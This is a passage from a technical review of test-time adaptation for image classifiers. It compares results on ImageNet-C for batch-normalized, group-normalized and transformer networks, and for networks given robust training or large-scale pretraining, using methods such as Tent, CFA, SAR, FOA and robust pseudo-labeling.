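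OriTTA improved accuracy over the unadapted network on all 15 corruptions, by between 3.5 points on brightness and 31.4 points on pixelation. A network without BN can therefore gain a lot from adaptation, at least with a method that avoids collapse. A full run over the 15 corruptions took 5.4 hours with OriTTA, compared with 1.3 hours without adaptation.

OriTTA's margin over the other methods may be inflated, because Hwang and colleagues chose its constants on this same combination of network and benchmark but ran the others with published settings. The broader result doesn't depend on that margin, since ReCAP and SaTeen also gained about 15 points.

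### How the gain compares with batch normalization

A fairer comparison between BN and GN networks counts only the gain from gradient updates, because the rest of a BN network's gain has no counterpart on a GN network.

ETA has been tested on both BN and GN networks. On the BN ResNet-50 that Sreeram and colleagues tested, ETA's updates raised accuracy from 31.7% with re-estimation alone to 48.4%, a gain of 16.7 points. On the GN network in *Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, ETA raised accuracy from 30.6% to 44.2%, a gain of 13.6 points, and accuracy improved on every corruption. The updates removed 24% of the remaining error on the BN network and 20% on the GN network, so most of their benefit seems to remain when BN is replaced with GN.

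The best results are also similar. CMF added 17.4 points to the re-estimated BN network, reaching 49.1%, and OriTTA added 19.0 points to the GN network, reaching 49.6%. The total gains differ more, with CMF removing 38% of the unadapted BN network's error and OriTTA removing 27% of the GN network's, because the BN figure includes the gain from re-estimation. These numbers come from different groups and methods, and one result used batches of 64 while the other used single images, so a gap of a few points means little.

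Hwang and colleagues also adapted a BN network while keeping its stored statistics. They used OriTTA to train only the scale and shift of a WideResNet-28-10, one image at a time, and reached 73.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5. Guha Majumdar and Saha measured 56.5% for the same architecture without adaptation and 79.6% after re-estimating the statistics.

Most of the older methods in that experiment gained nothing or did harm, which fits Wu and colleagues' finding that adaptation fails when the training statistics are kept. OriTTA's gain of about 17 points suggests that this failure is specific to the methods and settings they tried, and that gradient updates can provide much of the benefit of re-estimating the statistics.

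### Other ways to adapt a network without stored statistics

Another approach is feature alignment. ActMAD, from Mirza, Jané Soneira and colleagues (2022), in *ActMAD*, records the mean and variance of activations on clean images in several layers before deployment. At test time, it trains the network to bring the activations of each test batch back to those values. With recorded statistics $\hat{\mu}_l$ and $\hat{\sigma}_l^2$ for layer $l$, and batch statistics $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l^2$, the loss for that layer is

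$$L_l = |\mu_l - \hat{\mu}_l| + |\sigma_l^2 - \hat{\sigma}_l^2|$$

summed over every channel and every position in the image. An activation with the example channel's statistics would contribute $|1.5 - 0| + |0.16 - 1| = 2.34$.

Re-estimation changes the normalizer to fit the corrupted activations. ActMAD instead changes the weights until the activations fit the clean statistics, so it works on any architecture, although it needs a set of clean images in advance. It also lowers the error more than re-estimation where both are possible. On a BN ResNet-18 at severity 5, re-estimation lowered the error from 86.2% to 77.3%, and ActMAD lowered it to 66.0%.

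Another option is to add new layers and train those. *Buffer layers for Test-Time Adaptation* (Kim, Han and Hwang, 2025) attaches small convolutional modules to the early stages of a pretrained network. Each module's output is combined with the original activations using a learned weight. Existing methods such as Tent can train the modules alone or together with the normalization layers.

Kim and colleagues ran the same methods on a BN ResNet-50 and a GN ResNetV2-50, and the gains were much smaller on the GN network. With batches of 16, ordinary Tent lowered the BN network's error from 82.0% to 63.6% but left the GN network's error unchanged at 72.8%. The best result on the GN network was 65.5%, from CMF when both the new modules and the normalization layers were trained. That is a relative reduction of 10%, compared with 25% for the best method on the BN network.

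Kim and colleagues' results with smaller batches are harder to interpret. Every method did worse on the GN network than no adaptation, with errors of at least 94% for batches of two images and 82% for batches of four. Noisy normalization statistics can't be the cause, because a GN layer's output doesn't depend on the other images in the batch. Several of the same methods helped Hwang and colleagues' GN network with only one image at a time. Hwang and colleagues reduced the learning rate of these methods in proportion to the batch size, so one possible explanation for Kim and colleagues' higher errors is an unsuitable learning rate. The results for batches of 16 are probably more useful, but they come from a setup in which something other than normalization may have gone wrong.

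### Different training recipes

Pretrained GN and BN networks often differ in more than their normalization layers. For example, one may have trained for longer or on more heavily augmented images. These differences affect any comparison between a GN network and a BN network. They don't affect tests of whether adaptation improves a GN network, because those tests compare the same pretrained network before and after adaptation.

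Such a comparison can be misleading, as the public networks show. At severity 5, the unadapted GN network has 30.6% accuracy, while the BN network of Sreeram and colleagues has 18.2% before re-estimation and 31.7% after. By the earlier calculation, switching to GN would recover about 92% of the gain from re-estimation, compared with 30% for Schneider and colleagues' ResNet-50s. Re-estimation therefore seems mostly to repair a defect of BN in this pair of networks, but not in Schneider and colleagues' pair.

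Differences in severity and batch size may explain part of this disagreement, but differences in training probably contributed too. Hwang and colleagues took their GN network from timm, a model library whose own training recipes often use longer schedules and stronger augmentation than torchvision's original ResNet-50 recipe. Mirza and colleagues took their GN ResNet-50 weights from a third-party repository.

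Training alone can produce differences of this size. In Schneider and colleagues' tests, AugMix, which trains on mixtures of altered images, lowered the mCE of an unadapted BN ResNet-50 from 76.7 to 65.3. That is more than twice the improvement they found from switching to GN.

The results for single corruptions suggest that normalization explains at least some of the public GN network's lead. The GN network had 36.3% accuracy on low-contrast images, against 5.4% for the unadapted BN network, but the two were close on defocus blur, at 19.7% and 17.9%. We would expect this pattern if GN corrects changes that affect a whole picture, but training with random changes of contrast could produce a similar one.

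Schneider and colleagues' comparison is better controlled. The networks in each row of their table have the same depth and basic architecture, and their BN and Fixup ResNet-50s had nearly equal errors on clean images (23.9% and 24.2%). They trained the GN and Fixup networks themselves for 100 epochs (passes through the training images), but used torchvision's pretrained BN ResNet-50. Training length matters here, since they cite an error of 27.6% for a Fixup ResNet-50 trained on a shorter schedule.

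Schneider and colleagues' results on other images give a reason to suspect that some difference in training remains. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects from unusual viewpoints and against unusual backgrounds, the GN network had 70.8% error and the Fixup network 71.5%, against 78.2% for the BN network and 76.0% after re-estimation. GN and Fixup handle activations very differently, so a similar advantage for both could come from the way they were trained. But only the GN network kept an advantage over the unadapted BN network on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other artistic renditions. The GN network had 61.2% error, the Fixup network 65.0% and the unadapted BN network 63.8%.

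If better training did help the GN networks, the shares of 14% to 35% overstate the effect of changing the normalization, which would further weaken the claim about a BN defect. The evidence on gradient updates is less controlled because the BN and GN results come from networks with different training or different architectures. A direct test would adapt a matched pair, such as Wu and He's two ResNet-50s, with the same method, the same batches and separately tuned learning rates.

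## Does adaptation still help vision transformers?

Vision transformers use layer normalization (LN), unlike a batch-normalized ResNet. They also process images mainly with attention instead of stacked convolutions, and the common pretrained versions have a lower error on corrupted images before adaptation. In 2022, Kojima and colleagues published what they describe as the first study to verify that test-time adaptation works on vision transformers. They lowered the error of ViT-B16, a base-size vision transformer, on ImageNet-C at severity 5 from 61.9% to 43.9%, a relative reduction of 29%, by training only the scale and shift of the LN layers. The same method removed 28% of the error of a batch-normalized ResNet-50.

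### What a method can change in a transformer

ViT-B16 splits an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches and turns each patch into a token of 768 numbers. It places an extra class token at the front and adds a learned position vector to every token. Twelve blocks then process all 197 tokens. Each block first mixes information across tokens through attention and then transforms each token separately, with an LN layer before each step. At the end, a linear classifier uses only the class token.

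Kojima and colleagues tried updating the LN scale and shift, the starting value of the class token, the feature extractor (everything except the final classifier), or the whole network. They combined each choice with Tent, pseudo-labels from the network's top predictions, SHOT-IM, and their own class-conditional feature alignment (CFA). The table gives ViT-B16's error at severity 5, which was 61.9% without adaptation.

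| What changes | Tent | Pseudo-labels | SHOT-IM | CFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LN scale and shift | 50.6% | 55.7% | 45.7% | 43.9% |
| Class token | 59.4% | 60.6% | 59.9% | 58.2% |
| Feature extractor | 56.2% | 60.8% | 43.9% | 41.8% |
| All weights | 59.1% | 61.4% | 44.0% | 41.8% |

Changing the class token helps little with any method. It starts as a single vector, the same for every image, and can influence the patch tokens only through attention. The layer-norm parameters are also few (38,400 of about 86 million), but they act on every token in every block.

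Updating more weights made Tent and pseudo-labeling worse and made SHOT-IM and CFA better. Tent relies entirely on the network's own predictions, so updating more weights also gives the network more ways to become confidently wrong. SHOT-IM's diversity term and CFA's saved training statistics limit that risk. Kojima and colleagues conclude that a method with a suitable loss does not need to restrict which parameters it updates.

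The larger ViT-L16 behaved similarly. CFA lowered its error from 53.4% to 40.2% (a 25% relative reduction) when it updated only the LN parameters, and to 36.6% (31%) when it updated the feature extractor. Restricting updates to LN therefore partly explains why ViT-L16 gained less than the smaller network.

### What is out of date in a layer-normalized network

An LN layer stores no statistics, but the network learned its scale and shift on clean images. Suppose each feature of a token averages 0 over clean images, and the features within one token have a variance of 1. A corruption now adds 0.5 to half of the features of every token and subtracts 0.5 from the other half. The mean within each token stays at 0, and the variance rises to about $1 + 0.5^2 = 1.25$. After normalization, a feature from the first half averages

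$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{1.25}} \approx 0.45$$

instead of 0. LN reduces the shift slightly but cannot remove it, because it never compares a feature with its usual value. Lowering that feature's learned shift $\beta$ by 0.45 times its scale $\gamma$ would remove it completely.

Low contrast is a more realistic case. ViT-B16 misclassified 88.9% of low-contrast images, even though LN rescales every token. The position vectors may explain this. Suppose a patch's content contributes a variance of 1 to its token and the position vector contributes 0.25. Cutting the contrast to a tenth reduces the content's variance to 0.01, and its share of the total falls from 80% to 4%. LN then scales the token back up but doesn't change these shares. Adaptation with CFA reduced the error on all 15 corruptions. The largest reduction was on low contrast, from 88.9% to 54.4%, and the smallest was on brightness, from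 31.6% to 25.6%.

### How class-conditional feature alignment works

CFA first limits the range of the features. If $f(x)$ is the output of the feature extractor for an image $x$, the method computes

$$h(x) = \tanh\left(\text{LN}^{\dagger}(f(x))\right)$$

where $\text{LN}^{\dagger}$ is layer normalization without a learned scale and shift. Every value of $h$ then lies between −1 and 1. The statistics saved from the training images are the mean $\mu^s$ of $h$, its central moments $M_k^s$ (the average of $(h-\mu^s)^k$, which for $k=2$ is the variance) and a mean $\mu_c^s$ for each class $c$. A superscript $t$ marks the same quantities for the current test batch. The loss is

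$$\mathcal{L}_F = \frac{1}{2}\lVert \mu^s - \mu^t \rVert + \sum_{k=2}^{K} \frac{1}{2^k}\lVert M_k^s - M_k^t \rVert$$

$$\mathcal{L}_C = \frac{1}{2|C'|}\sum_{c \in C'} \lVert \mu_c^s - \mu_c^t \rVert, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_F + \lambda \mathcal{L}_C$$

Here $C'$ is the set of classes that the network predicts in the batch, and Kojima and colleagues set $K=3$ and $\lambda=1$.

A random batch of 64 images from 1,000 equally common classes contains about 62 different classes. The batch mean of a class is therefore usually the feature vector of one image, and $\mathcal{L}_C$ pulls that vector toward the training mean of the image's predicted class, which is the wrong mean if the prediction is wrong. $\mathcal{L}_F$ uses no predictions. It also works against collapse, because a network that produced nearly the same features for every image would have a feature variance close to zero,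 far from the saved variance.

On ViT-B16, $\mathcal{L}_F$ alone gave an error of 46.7%, $\mathcal{L}_C$ alone 45.3% and the two together 43.9%. Matching only the means gave 44.0%, so the higher moments contributed almost nothing. Limiting the range mattered more when the loss included many moments, and omitting it with $K=5$ raised the error to 52.3%.

Like ActMAD, CFA changes the network until its features fit the clean statistics, but it compares only the final features.

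### Tent and gradient clipping

Kojima and colleagues' results for Tent depend on a safeguard that the original method did not have. Gradient clipping limits the length of the gradient vector $g$, which gives the direction and size of an update. With a limit of 1,

$$g \leftarrow g \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{1}{\lVert g \rVert}\right)$$

so a gradient of length 50 keeps its direction but shrinks to length 1. A few badly misclassified images can then no longer throw the network far off course in one step.

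Clipping made little difference on mild corruptions. For Gaussian noise at severity 3, Tent lowered ViT-B16's error from 35.6% to 30.5% without clipping and 31.1% with it. At severity 4, where the unadapted error was 52.0%, Tent averaged 59.8% without clipping, with a standard deviation of 23 points over three orderings of the images. Clipping lowered the average to 41.6%. At severity 5, Tent failed almost completely without clipping (97.3% error), but with clipping it lowered the error from 77.7% to 66.3%.

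Kojima and colleagues also created a sixth, harsher level of noise, on which the unadapted network had 92.7% error. Tent raised the error to 99.1% despite the clipping, while CFA lowered it to 72.0%. The clipping limit is also hard to choose in advance. Niu and colleagues found that when images arrived sorted by class, a limit of 1 did not prevent collapse and a limit of 0.1 left only a marginal gain.

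Even with clipping, Tent made ViT-B16 worse on shot noise and snow at severity 5. Those two corruptions account for a little over half of the 6.7-point difference in average error between Tent and CFA. On the other 13, Tent helped a lot, reducing average error from 61.0% to 46.6%, while CFA reduced it to 43.0%.

### The same method on twelve backbones

Kojima and colleagues ran CFA on twelve pretrained networks with the same learning rate, batch size and clipping limit. Besides the plain vision transformers, these include:

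- DeiT, a vision transformer whose training includes imitating another network's predictions.
- AugReg, a vision transformer whose training uses more data augmentation and regularization.
- BeiT, a vision transformer with self-supervised pretraining.
- MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention with simple fully connected layers but keeps LN.

In the names below, S, B and L mean small, base and large. CFA trained the scale and shift of the BN layers in the ResNets and of the LN layers in the other models. The last column is the share of the lost accuracy that adaptation recovered, calculated as the absolute gain divided by the difference between the errors on corrupted and clean images.

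| Backbone | Clean error | Unadapted | CFA | Absolute gain | Relative reduction | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24.8% | 82.0% | 58.8% | 23.2 | 28% | 41% |
| ResNet-101 | 23.4% | 77.4% | 55.3% | 22.1 | 29% | 41% |
| MLP-Mixer-L16 | 28.2% | 77.1% | 56.3% | 20.8 | 27% | 43% |
| MLP-Mixer-B16 | 23.5% | 73.3% | 52.4% | 20.9 | 29% | 42% |
| ViT-B16 | 18.6% | 61.9% | 43.9% | 18.0 | 29% | 42% |
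| DeiT-S16 | 19.0% | 59.9% | 46.0% | 13.9 | 23% | 34% |
| ViT-L16 | 17.1% | 53.4% | 40.2% | 13.2 | 25% | 36% |
| DeiT-B16 | 16.8% | 52.9% | 39.9% | 13.0 | 25% | 36% |
| ViT-B16-AugReg | 15.6% | 49.0% | 37.6% | 11.4 | 23% | 34% |
| BeiT-B16 | 15.0% | 48.3% | 35.4% | 12.9 | 27% | 39% |
| ViT-L16-AugReg | 14.3% | 39.1% | 32.1% | 7.0 | 18% | 28% |
| BeiT-L16 | 12.7% | 35.9% | 26.0% | 9.9 | 28% | 43% |

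The absolute gain from adaptation shrinks as the backbones improve, from an average of 21.8 points for the four weakest networks to 10.3 for the four strongest. The relative reduction in error falls much less, from an average of 28% to 24%. Most of the decline in points therefore occurs because the stronger networks have less error to remove.

ResNet-101 (BN) and MLP-Mixer-L16 (LN) are useful to compare because they start within 0.3 points of each other. CFA removes 22.1 points from ResNet-101 and 20.8 from MLP-Mixer-L16, so a large gain in points evidently doesn't require BN.

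The ResNets may have had an advantage in this comparison. If CFA re-estimated normalization statistics on the test batches, as Tent does, the ResNets' gains include the effect of that re-estimation. Sreeram and colleagues found that re-estimation alone reduced a ResNet-50's error from 81.8% to 68.3%. CFA's error of 58.8% is about 9.5 points lower, so its trained parameters would account for a 14% reduction in the remaining error. On ViT-B16, the trained parameters account for the whole 29% reduction. The 14% is only a rough estimate because the two ResNet figures come from different groups.

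The results are less favorable to adaptation when we compare networks of the same architecture. AugReg changes a vision transformer's training but not its architecture. It lowers ViT-B16's error before adaptation by 12.9 points, but the relative error reduction from CFA also falls, from 29% to 23%. For ViT-L16, the reduction falls from 25% to 18%. One would expect this if adaptation partly made up for poor training. BeiT is an exception, since BeiT-L16 starts from a lower error than ViT-L16-AugReg and CFA still reduces its error by 28%. Whether better starting accuracy reduces the relative gain seems to depend on where the accuracy comes from.

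The trend also depends on the method. SHOT-IM, which needs no saved training statistics, reduced ResNet-50's error by 28%, matching CFA, but reduced BeiT-L16's by only 21% and ViT-L16-AugReg's by only 15%. Tent reduced BeiT-L16's error by just 6%. Someone who tested only Tent could easily conclude that adaptation helps strong transformers very little.

Adaptation hardly changed the ranking of the backbones. The adapted ResNet-50, at 58.8% error, was still worse than six of the unadapted transformers. Someone free to choose a network would therefore reduce error more by switching to one of these six than by adapting a ResNet-50.

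### Where the 19.8% headline comes from

Kojima and colleagues report 19.8% error for BeiT-L16 with CFA, averaged over all five severities, compared with 44.0% for Tent on a ResNet-50. Unadapted BeiT-L16 has 24.5% error on the same measure, so 19.5 of the 24.2 points between the two results, or about four fifths, are present before CFA is applied.

Using Tent on both networks separates the effect of the backbone from that of the method more cleanly. Tent on BeiT-L16 reached an error of 22.1%, so changing only the backbone lowers the error by 21.9 points. Replacing Tent with CFA lowers it by another 2.3 points. By this calculation, the new method accounts for about a tenth of the improvement over the earlier record.

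CFA still did a substantial amount for BeiT-L16, as the results by severity show.

| Severity | Unadapted | Tent | CFA | Relative reduction with CFA | Share of loss recovered with CFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.8% | 15.4% | 15.3% | 9% | 37% |
| 2 | 20.3% | 17.9% | 17.5% | 14% | 37% |
| 3 | 22.5% | 19.6% | 18.7% | 17% | 39% |
| 4 | 27.2% | 24.0% | 21.5% | 21% | 39% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 33.6% | 26.0% | 28% | 43% |
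| Average | 24.5% | 22.1% | 19.8% | 19% | 40% |

At severity 1, CFA removes only 9% of BeiT-L16's error, but the network already misclassifies 12.7% of clean images. The corruption adds 4.1 points of error, and CFA recovers 1.5 of them. CFA recovers a nearly constant share of the accuracy lost to corruption across the severities. Relative error reduction can therefore understate the benefit of adaptation for a strong network on mild corruptions, where clean error makes up most of the total.

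### One ViT-Base with several starting points

Papers report very different accuracies for an unadapted base-size vision transformer on ImageNet-C at severity 5. Niu and colleagues report 29.9% in their 2023 paper on SAR. Kojima and colleagues report error rates that correspond to accuracies of 38.1% for ViT-B16 and 51.0% for its AugReg version. *Test-Time Model Adaptation with Only Forward Passes* (Niu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) reports 55.5%.

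Different pretrained weights explain at least part of this range. Kojima and colleagues list the same timm model name for ViT-B16 and its AugReg version, but they took the two from different releases of the library (0.4.9 and 0.5.0). Clean-image error is 18.6% for ViT-B16 and 15.6% for the AugReg version, so naming only the architecture and the library doesn't identify the network. The network in the 2024 paper had 14.8% clean error, which is close to the AugReg figure but not equal to it.

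The lowest figure is harder to explain. The 2023 ViT classified 9.5% of images with Gaussian noise correctly, compared with 56.8% for the 2024 ViT. On brightened images, the 2023 ViT reached 54.7%, while the batch-normalized ResNet-50 in the same experiment reached 58.9%. But on low-contrast images, the 2023 ViT did better than the 2024 ViT, at 44.1% against 32.6%.

A mismatch in input scaling could produce such a pattern. Before an image enters a network, the software subtracts a constant from each color channel and divides by another. Kojima and colleagues list 0.5 for both constants for their ViTs, which maps pixel values from the range 0 to 1 onto the range −1 to 1. For the ResNets, they list a mean of 0.485 and a standard deviation of 0.229 for the red channel. A ViT that received images scaled for a ResNet would see red values from

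$$\frac{0-0.485}{0.229} \approx -2.1 \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{1-0.485}{0.229} \approx 2.2$$

which is about twice the contrast it learned to expect. That might help with low-contrast images and hurt with most others. A different set of weights could have the same effect, though. The main text of each of the two papers names only public model libraries as the origin of the weights, so the cause remains open.

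Whatever its cause, the difference in starting accuracy changes how useful adaptation appears. In the 2023 experiment with single images, SAR raised accuracy from 29.9% to 56.3%, a gain of 26.4 points that removed 38% of the error. In the 2024 experiment with batches of 64, it raised accuracy from 55.5% to 62.7%, a gain of 7.2 points that removed 16% of the error. The starting accuracies differ by 25.6 points, but the final accuracies differ by only 6.4. Batch size may account for some of this, but adaptation seems to correct most of the problem that lowered the 2023 network's accuracy. If that problem was an error in input scaling, much of the larger gain would come from correcting that error.

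The 2023 paper also shows that models with similar starting accuracy can gain different amounts from adaptation. Its group-normalized ResNet-50 started at 30.6%, close to the ViT, but SAR with single images raised it to only 34.5%.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

The 2024 paper tests whether adaptation can help a transformer that starts from 55.5%. Niu and colleagues designed their method, FOA, for devices that cannot compute gradients. It adds three learned tokens, called a prompt, to the input and leaves every weight unchanged. For each batch, an evolution strategy draws 28 candidate prompts, tries them all and shifts its search toward the ones that score best. The score, where lower is better, is

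$$\sum_{x} H(\hat{y}(x)) + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( \lVert \mu_i^t - \mu_i^s \rVert + \lVert \sigma_i^t - \sigma_i^s \rVert \right)$$

The left part is the entropy that Tent minimizes. The right part compares the mean and standard deviation of the class token after each of the $N$ layers with values saved from clean images. 32 unlabeled images were enough to compute these values. FOA also corrects the final features by moving their running average back to the clean average. This correction alone raised accuracy from 55.5% to 59.1% without any training, so it is a rough transformer counterpart to statistics re-estimation.

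The full method reached 66.3% accuracy and improved results on all 15 corruptions. Another experiment by Niu and colleagues is more informative about transformers in general. They trained the LN parameters with ordinary gradients, using the same score as the loss, and accuracy rose to 70.5%. Minimizing only the entropy over the same parameters, as Tent does, gave 59.6%.

This 15-point gain removed 34% of the error and recovered about half of the accuracy lost to corruption. Both figures are higher than those for any backbone in Kojima and colleagues' table, although this network started with less error (44.5%) than all but two of them. However, the weight $\lambda$ was twice as large on ImageNet-C as on ImageNet-R, so the setting may suit this benchmark particularly well.

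Tent's average gain was a modest 4.1 points, again because of a collapse. Its accuracy on fog fell from 65.7% to 2.3%, but it gained an average of 8.9 points on the other 14 corruptions.

In *Adapt in the Wild*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the correlation between a network's features stays stable or falls when adaptation helps, and rises abruptly when the network collapses in this way. Their method, SAR², therefore adds a penalty on correlated features to SAR. It also penalizes features that lean toward a single class. Both penalties are applied to running averages for each class, so the method can work with small batches.

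In the most recent comparison, Hwang and colleagues (2026) adapted a ViT-B/16 and a group-normalized ResNet-50 under the same conditions, one image at a time. They averaged the results over ten random seeds.

| Method | Accuracy at severity 5 |
|---|---|
| Tent | 51.0% |
| SAR | 57.8% |
| EATA | 62.2% |
| DeYO | 62.9% |
| SaTeen | 64.7% |
| ReCAP | 65.0% |
| OriTTA | 65.6% |

The top three methods are within a point of one another, and OriTTA's lead over ReCAP is smaller than the standard deviation of ReCAP's results. On the group-normalized ResNet-50, OriTTA led ReCAP by 2.7 points. The transformer's smaller feature space may explain part of this difference. It has 768 features for 1,000 classes, which leaves no irrelevant dimensions for OriTTA to exclude.

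How much these methods improved the transformer depends on its starting accuracy. Hwang and colleagues followed the SAR paper in choosing backbones, and their result for SAR is within 1.5 points of that paper's result for single images. Their network therefore probably started near 29.9%. The table shows how large a gain OriTTA's final accuracy of 65.6% would be from each published starting point.

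| Starting accuracy | Absolute gain | Relative error reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 29.9% | 35.7 | 51% |
| 38.1% | 27.5 | 44% |
| 51.0% | 14.6 | 30% |
| 55.5% | 10.1 | 23% |

OriTTA would appear to halve the error, and to help a transformer far more than any method has helped a BN ResNet-50, if its gain were measured from the lowest starting accuracy. If the same final accuracy were compared with the highest starting accuracy, the gain would be smaller than the one Niu and colleagues obtained in 2024 by training the LN parameters.

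## Does adaptation still help networks made robust by augmentation or large-scale pretraining?

Better training can lower a network's error on corrupted images without changing its architecture. If adaptation mostly makes up for poor training, its gains should shrink in better-trained versions of the same network. Schneider and colleagues tested this by re-estimating the normalization statistics of BN networks trained for robustness. This lowered the mCE of a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix from 65.3 to 51.0, a gain of 14.3 points, compared with 14.5 for the standard ResNet-50.

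### Batch-normalized networks trained on altered images

Like AugMix, the other training methods alter the ImageNet photographs. Stylized ImageNet replaces a photograph's textures with those of a painting. Adversarial noise training adds noise chosen to cause as many errors as possible. DeepAugment passes photographs through image-to-image networks with distorted weights.

| Network and training | Unadapted mCE | Re-estimated | Gain | Relative reduction |
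|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.7 | 62.2 | 14.5 | 19% |
| ResNet-50, Stylized ImageNet | 69.3 | 59.5 | 9.8 | 14% |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 65.3 | 51.0 | 14.3 | 22% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial noise | 63.4 | 53.6 | 9.8 | 15% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial noise and Stylized ImageNet | 60.7 | 53.6 | 7.1 | 12% |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment | 60.4 | 49.4 | 11.0 | 18% |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 45.4 | 8.2 | 15% |
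| Assemble Net | 52.3 | 50.1 | 2.2 | 4% |
| ResNeXt-101, standard | 66.6 | 56.7 | 9.9 | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101, DeepAugment and AugMix | 44.5 | 38.0 | 6.5 | 15% |

On a ResNet-50, AugMix alone lowers the mCE by 11.4 points and re-estimation alone by 14.5. Using both lowers it by 25.7, almost the full sum of 25.9, which suggests that they correct mostly different errors. Re-estimation overlaps more with the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix. Their separate gains add up to 37.6 points, but the joint gain is 31.3.

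ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet that splits its convolutions into parallel groups, gives the clearest result. Training with DeepAugment and AugMix lowered its mCE before adaptation by 22.1 points. Re-estimation removed 15% of the error with or without that training, so the absolute gain shrank only because there was less error to remove.

Assemble Net, a ResNet-50 that combines several published improvements, gained much less than the other networks. Schneider and colleagues report an improvement of 1.2 points, but the two scores they give differ by 2.2. The larger figure is probably right, because they also report that accuracy rose from 59.2% to 60.8%, which removes about 4% of the error. They don't explain why the gain was small.

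### Networks pretrained on Instagram images

The best evidence for the sceptical view comes from three more networks that Schneider and colleagues tested, all ResNeXt-101s with BN layers. In the network names, 32x8d means 32 parallel groups that start out 8 channels wide, and 32x48d is a much wider version.

| Network | Training images | Unadapted mCE | Re-estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 32x8d | ImageNet | 66.6 | 56.7 |
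| ResNeXt-101 32x8d | 3.5 billion from Instagram, then ImageNet | 51.7 | 51.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 32x48d | 3.5 billion from Instagram, then ImageNet | 45.7 | 47.3 |

Pretraining on Instagram images removed almost all of the gain from re-estimation in the smaller network, and re-estimation made the larger network worse. A network with BN layers therefore doesn't always gain from re-estimation.

A low starting error doesn't explain this result. The 32x8d network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix started from a lower mCE than the Instagram-pretrained one (44.5 against 51.7), and re-estimation still lowered its mCE by 6.5 points. The two networks have the same architecture, so the kind of training must matter.

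Schneider and colleagues suggest that pretraining on so much data can remove the shift in means and variances between clean and corrupted images. The stored statistics would then still fit corrupted images, so replacing them would not help. This is plausible but untested, because they report layer-by-layer shifts only for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Making the same measurements on the Instagram-pretrained networks would show whether the shift is gone.

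Their explanation also doesn't account for the larger network, whose mCE rose by 1.6 points. If the old and new statistics were nearly the same, the error should have barely changed. On clean images, which involve no shift, a standard ResNet-50 with re-estimated statistics approaches its original accuracy as the batch grows. Either the larger network's statistics still shifted in a way that increased its error, or the new estimates were noisy. The smaller network's average change near zero could also result from gains on some corruptions offsetting losses on others.

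The amount of data may not be the main factor either. Schneider and colleagues also tested three ResNets from SimCLRv2, a self-supervised method that first trains a network without labels to match differently altered copies of the same photograph, then fine-tunes it with labels. The pretraining uses ImageNet photographs, so these networks were trained on no larger a collection than a standard ResNet.

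| SimCLRv2 network | Unadapted mCE | Re-estimated | Standard version, unadapted | Standard version, re-estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 72.4 | 68.0 | 76.7 | 62.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 66.6 | 65.1 | 69.0 | 59.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 63.7 | 64.2 | 69.3 | 58.0 |

The SimCLRv2 networks all scored better than their standard versions before adaptation but worse after it. A standard ResNet-50 with re-estimated statistics beat even the SimCLRv2 ResNet-152. The gain from adaptation can therefore nearly disappear even without pretraining on billions of extra images. These results call for some caution because Schneider and colleagues converted the SimCLRv2 networks from one software library to another, which lowered accuracy on clean images by about 0.7 points, and processed the images differently.

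In both pretrained families, re-estimation helped the larger networks less and harmed the largest. Size alone can't explain this, since the standard ResNet-152 gained 11.3 points. Perhaps pretraining, unlike standard training, makes large networks depend on details of the stored statistics, but none of these experiments tests that.

### Gradient updates on the same networks

Re-estimation is only one form of adaptation. In *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, 2022), several of the researchers from the earlier experiments also trained the Instagram-pretrained network's affine parameters. Its mCE fell from 51.7 to 40.9.

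Their method, robust pseudo-labeling (RPL), takes the network's most probable class for an image as its label. The usual cross-entropy loss pushes the network hard toward that label even when the guess is poor. RPL replaces it with

$$\ell(x, i) = \frac{1 - p(i \mid x)^q}{q}$$

where $p(i \mid x)$ is the probability of the guessed class $i$ and $q$ is a constant between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches 0, the loss approaches cross-entropy. At $q = 1$ it is simply $1 - p$. Rusak and colleagues used $q = 0.8$.

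The gradient on the guessed class's score (or logit) has magnitude $1 - p$ under cross-entropy and $p^q(1-p)$ under RPL, where $p$ is $p(i \mid x)$. For a guess with a probability of 0.9, the magnitudes are almost the same, 0.10 under cross-entropy and 0.092 under RPL. For a guess with a probability of 0.1, which can easily be the highest among 1,000 classes, they are 0.90 and 0.14. Uncertain guesses therefore have much less influence under RPL than under cross-entropy, but RPL doesn't discard them.

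RPL worked better than discarding pseudo-labels below a confidence threshold. On the four ImageNet-C corruptions reserved for tuning, a ResNet-50 had an mCE of 69.5 without adaptation. Ordinary pseudo-labels lowered it to 53.8, or to 51.9 when those with a probability below 0.5 were discarded. RPL lowered it to 49.7 without a threshold.

Rusak and colleagues re-estimated the statistics of every BN network except EfficientNet-L2, so most of their total gains combine the effect of re-estimation with that of the rest of the adaptation. They also report scores after re-estimation alone, so the two effects can be separated. EfficientNet-L2 has 480 million parameters. Its training method, Noisy Student, used 300 million additional images labeled by another network and added noise to make the task harder.

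| Network and training | Unadapted mCE | Re-estimated | With RPL | Reduction from re-estimation | Further reduction from updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.7 | 62.8 | 50.5 | 18% | 20% |
| ResNeXt-101, standard | 66.6 | 56.8 | 43.2 | 15% | 24% |
| ResNeXt-101, Instagram | 51.7 | 51.8 | 40.9 | 0% | 21% |
| ResNeXt-101, DeepAugment and AugMix | 44.5 | 38.1 | 34.8 | 14% | 9% |
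| EfficientNet-L2, Noisy Student | 28.9 | not applied | 22.0 | not applied | 24% |

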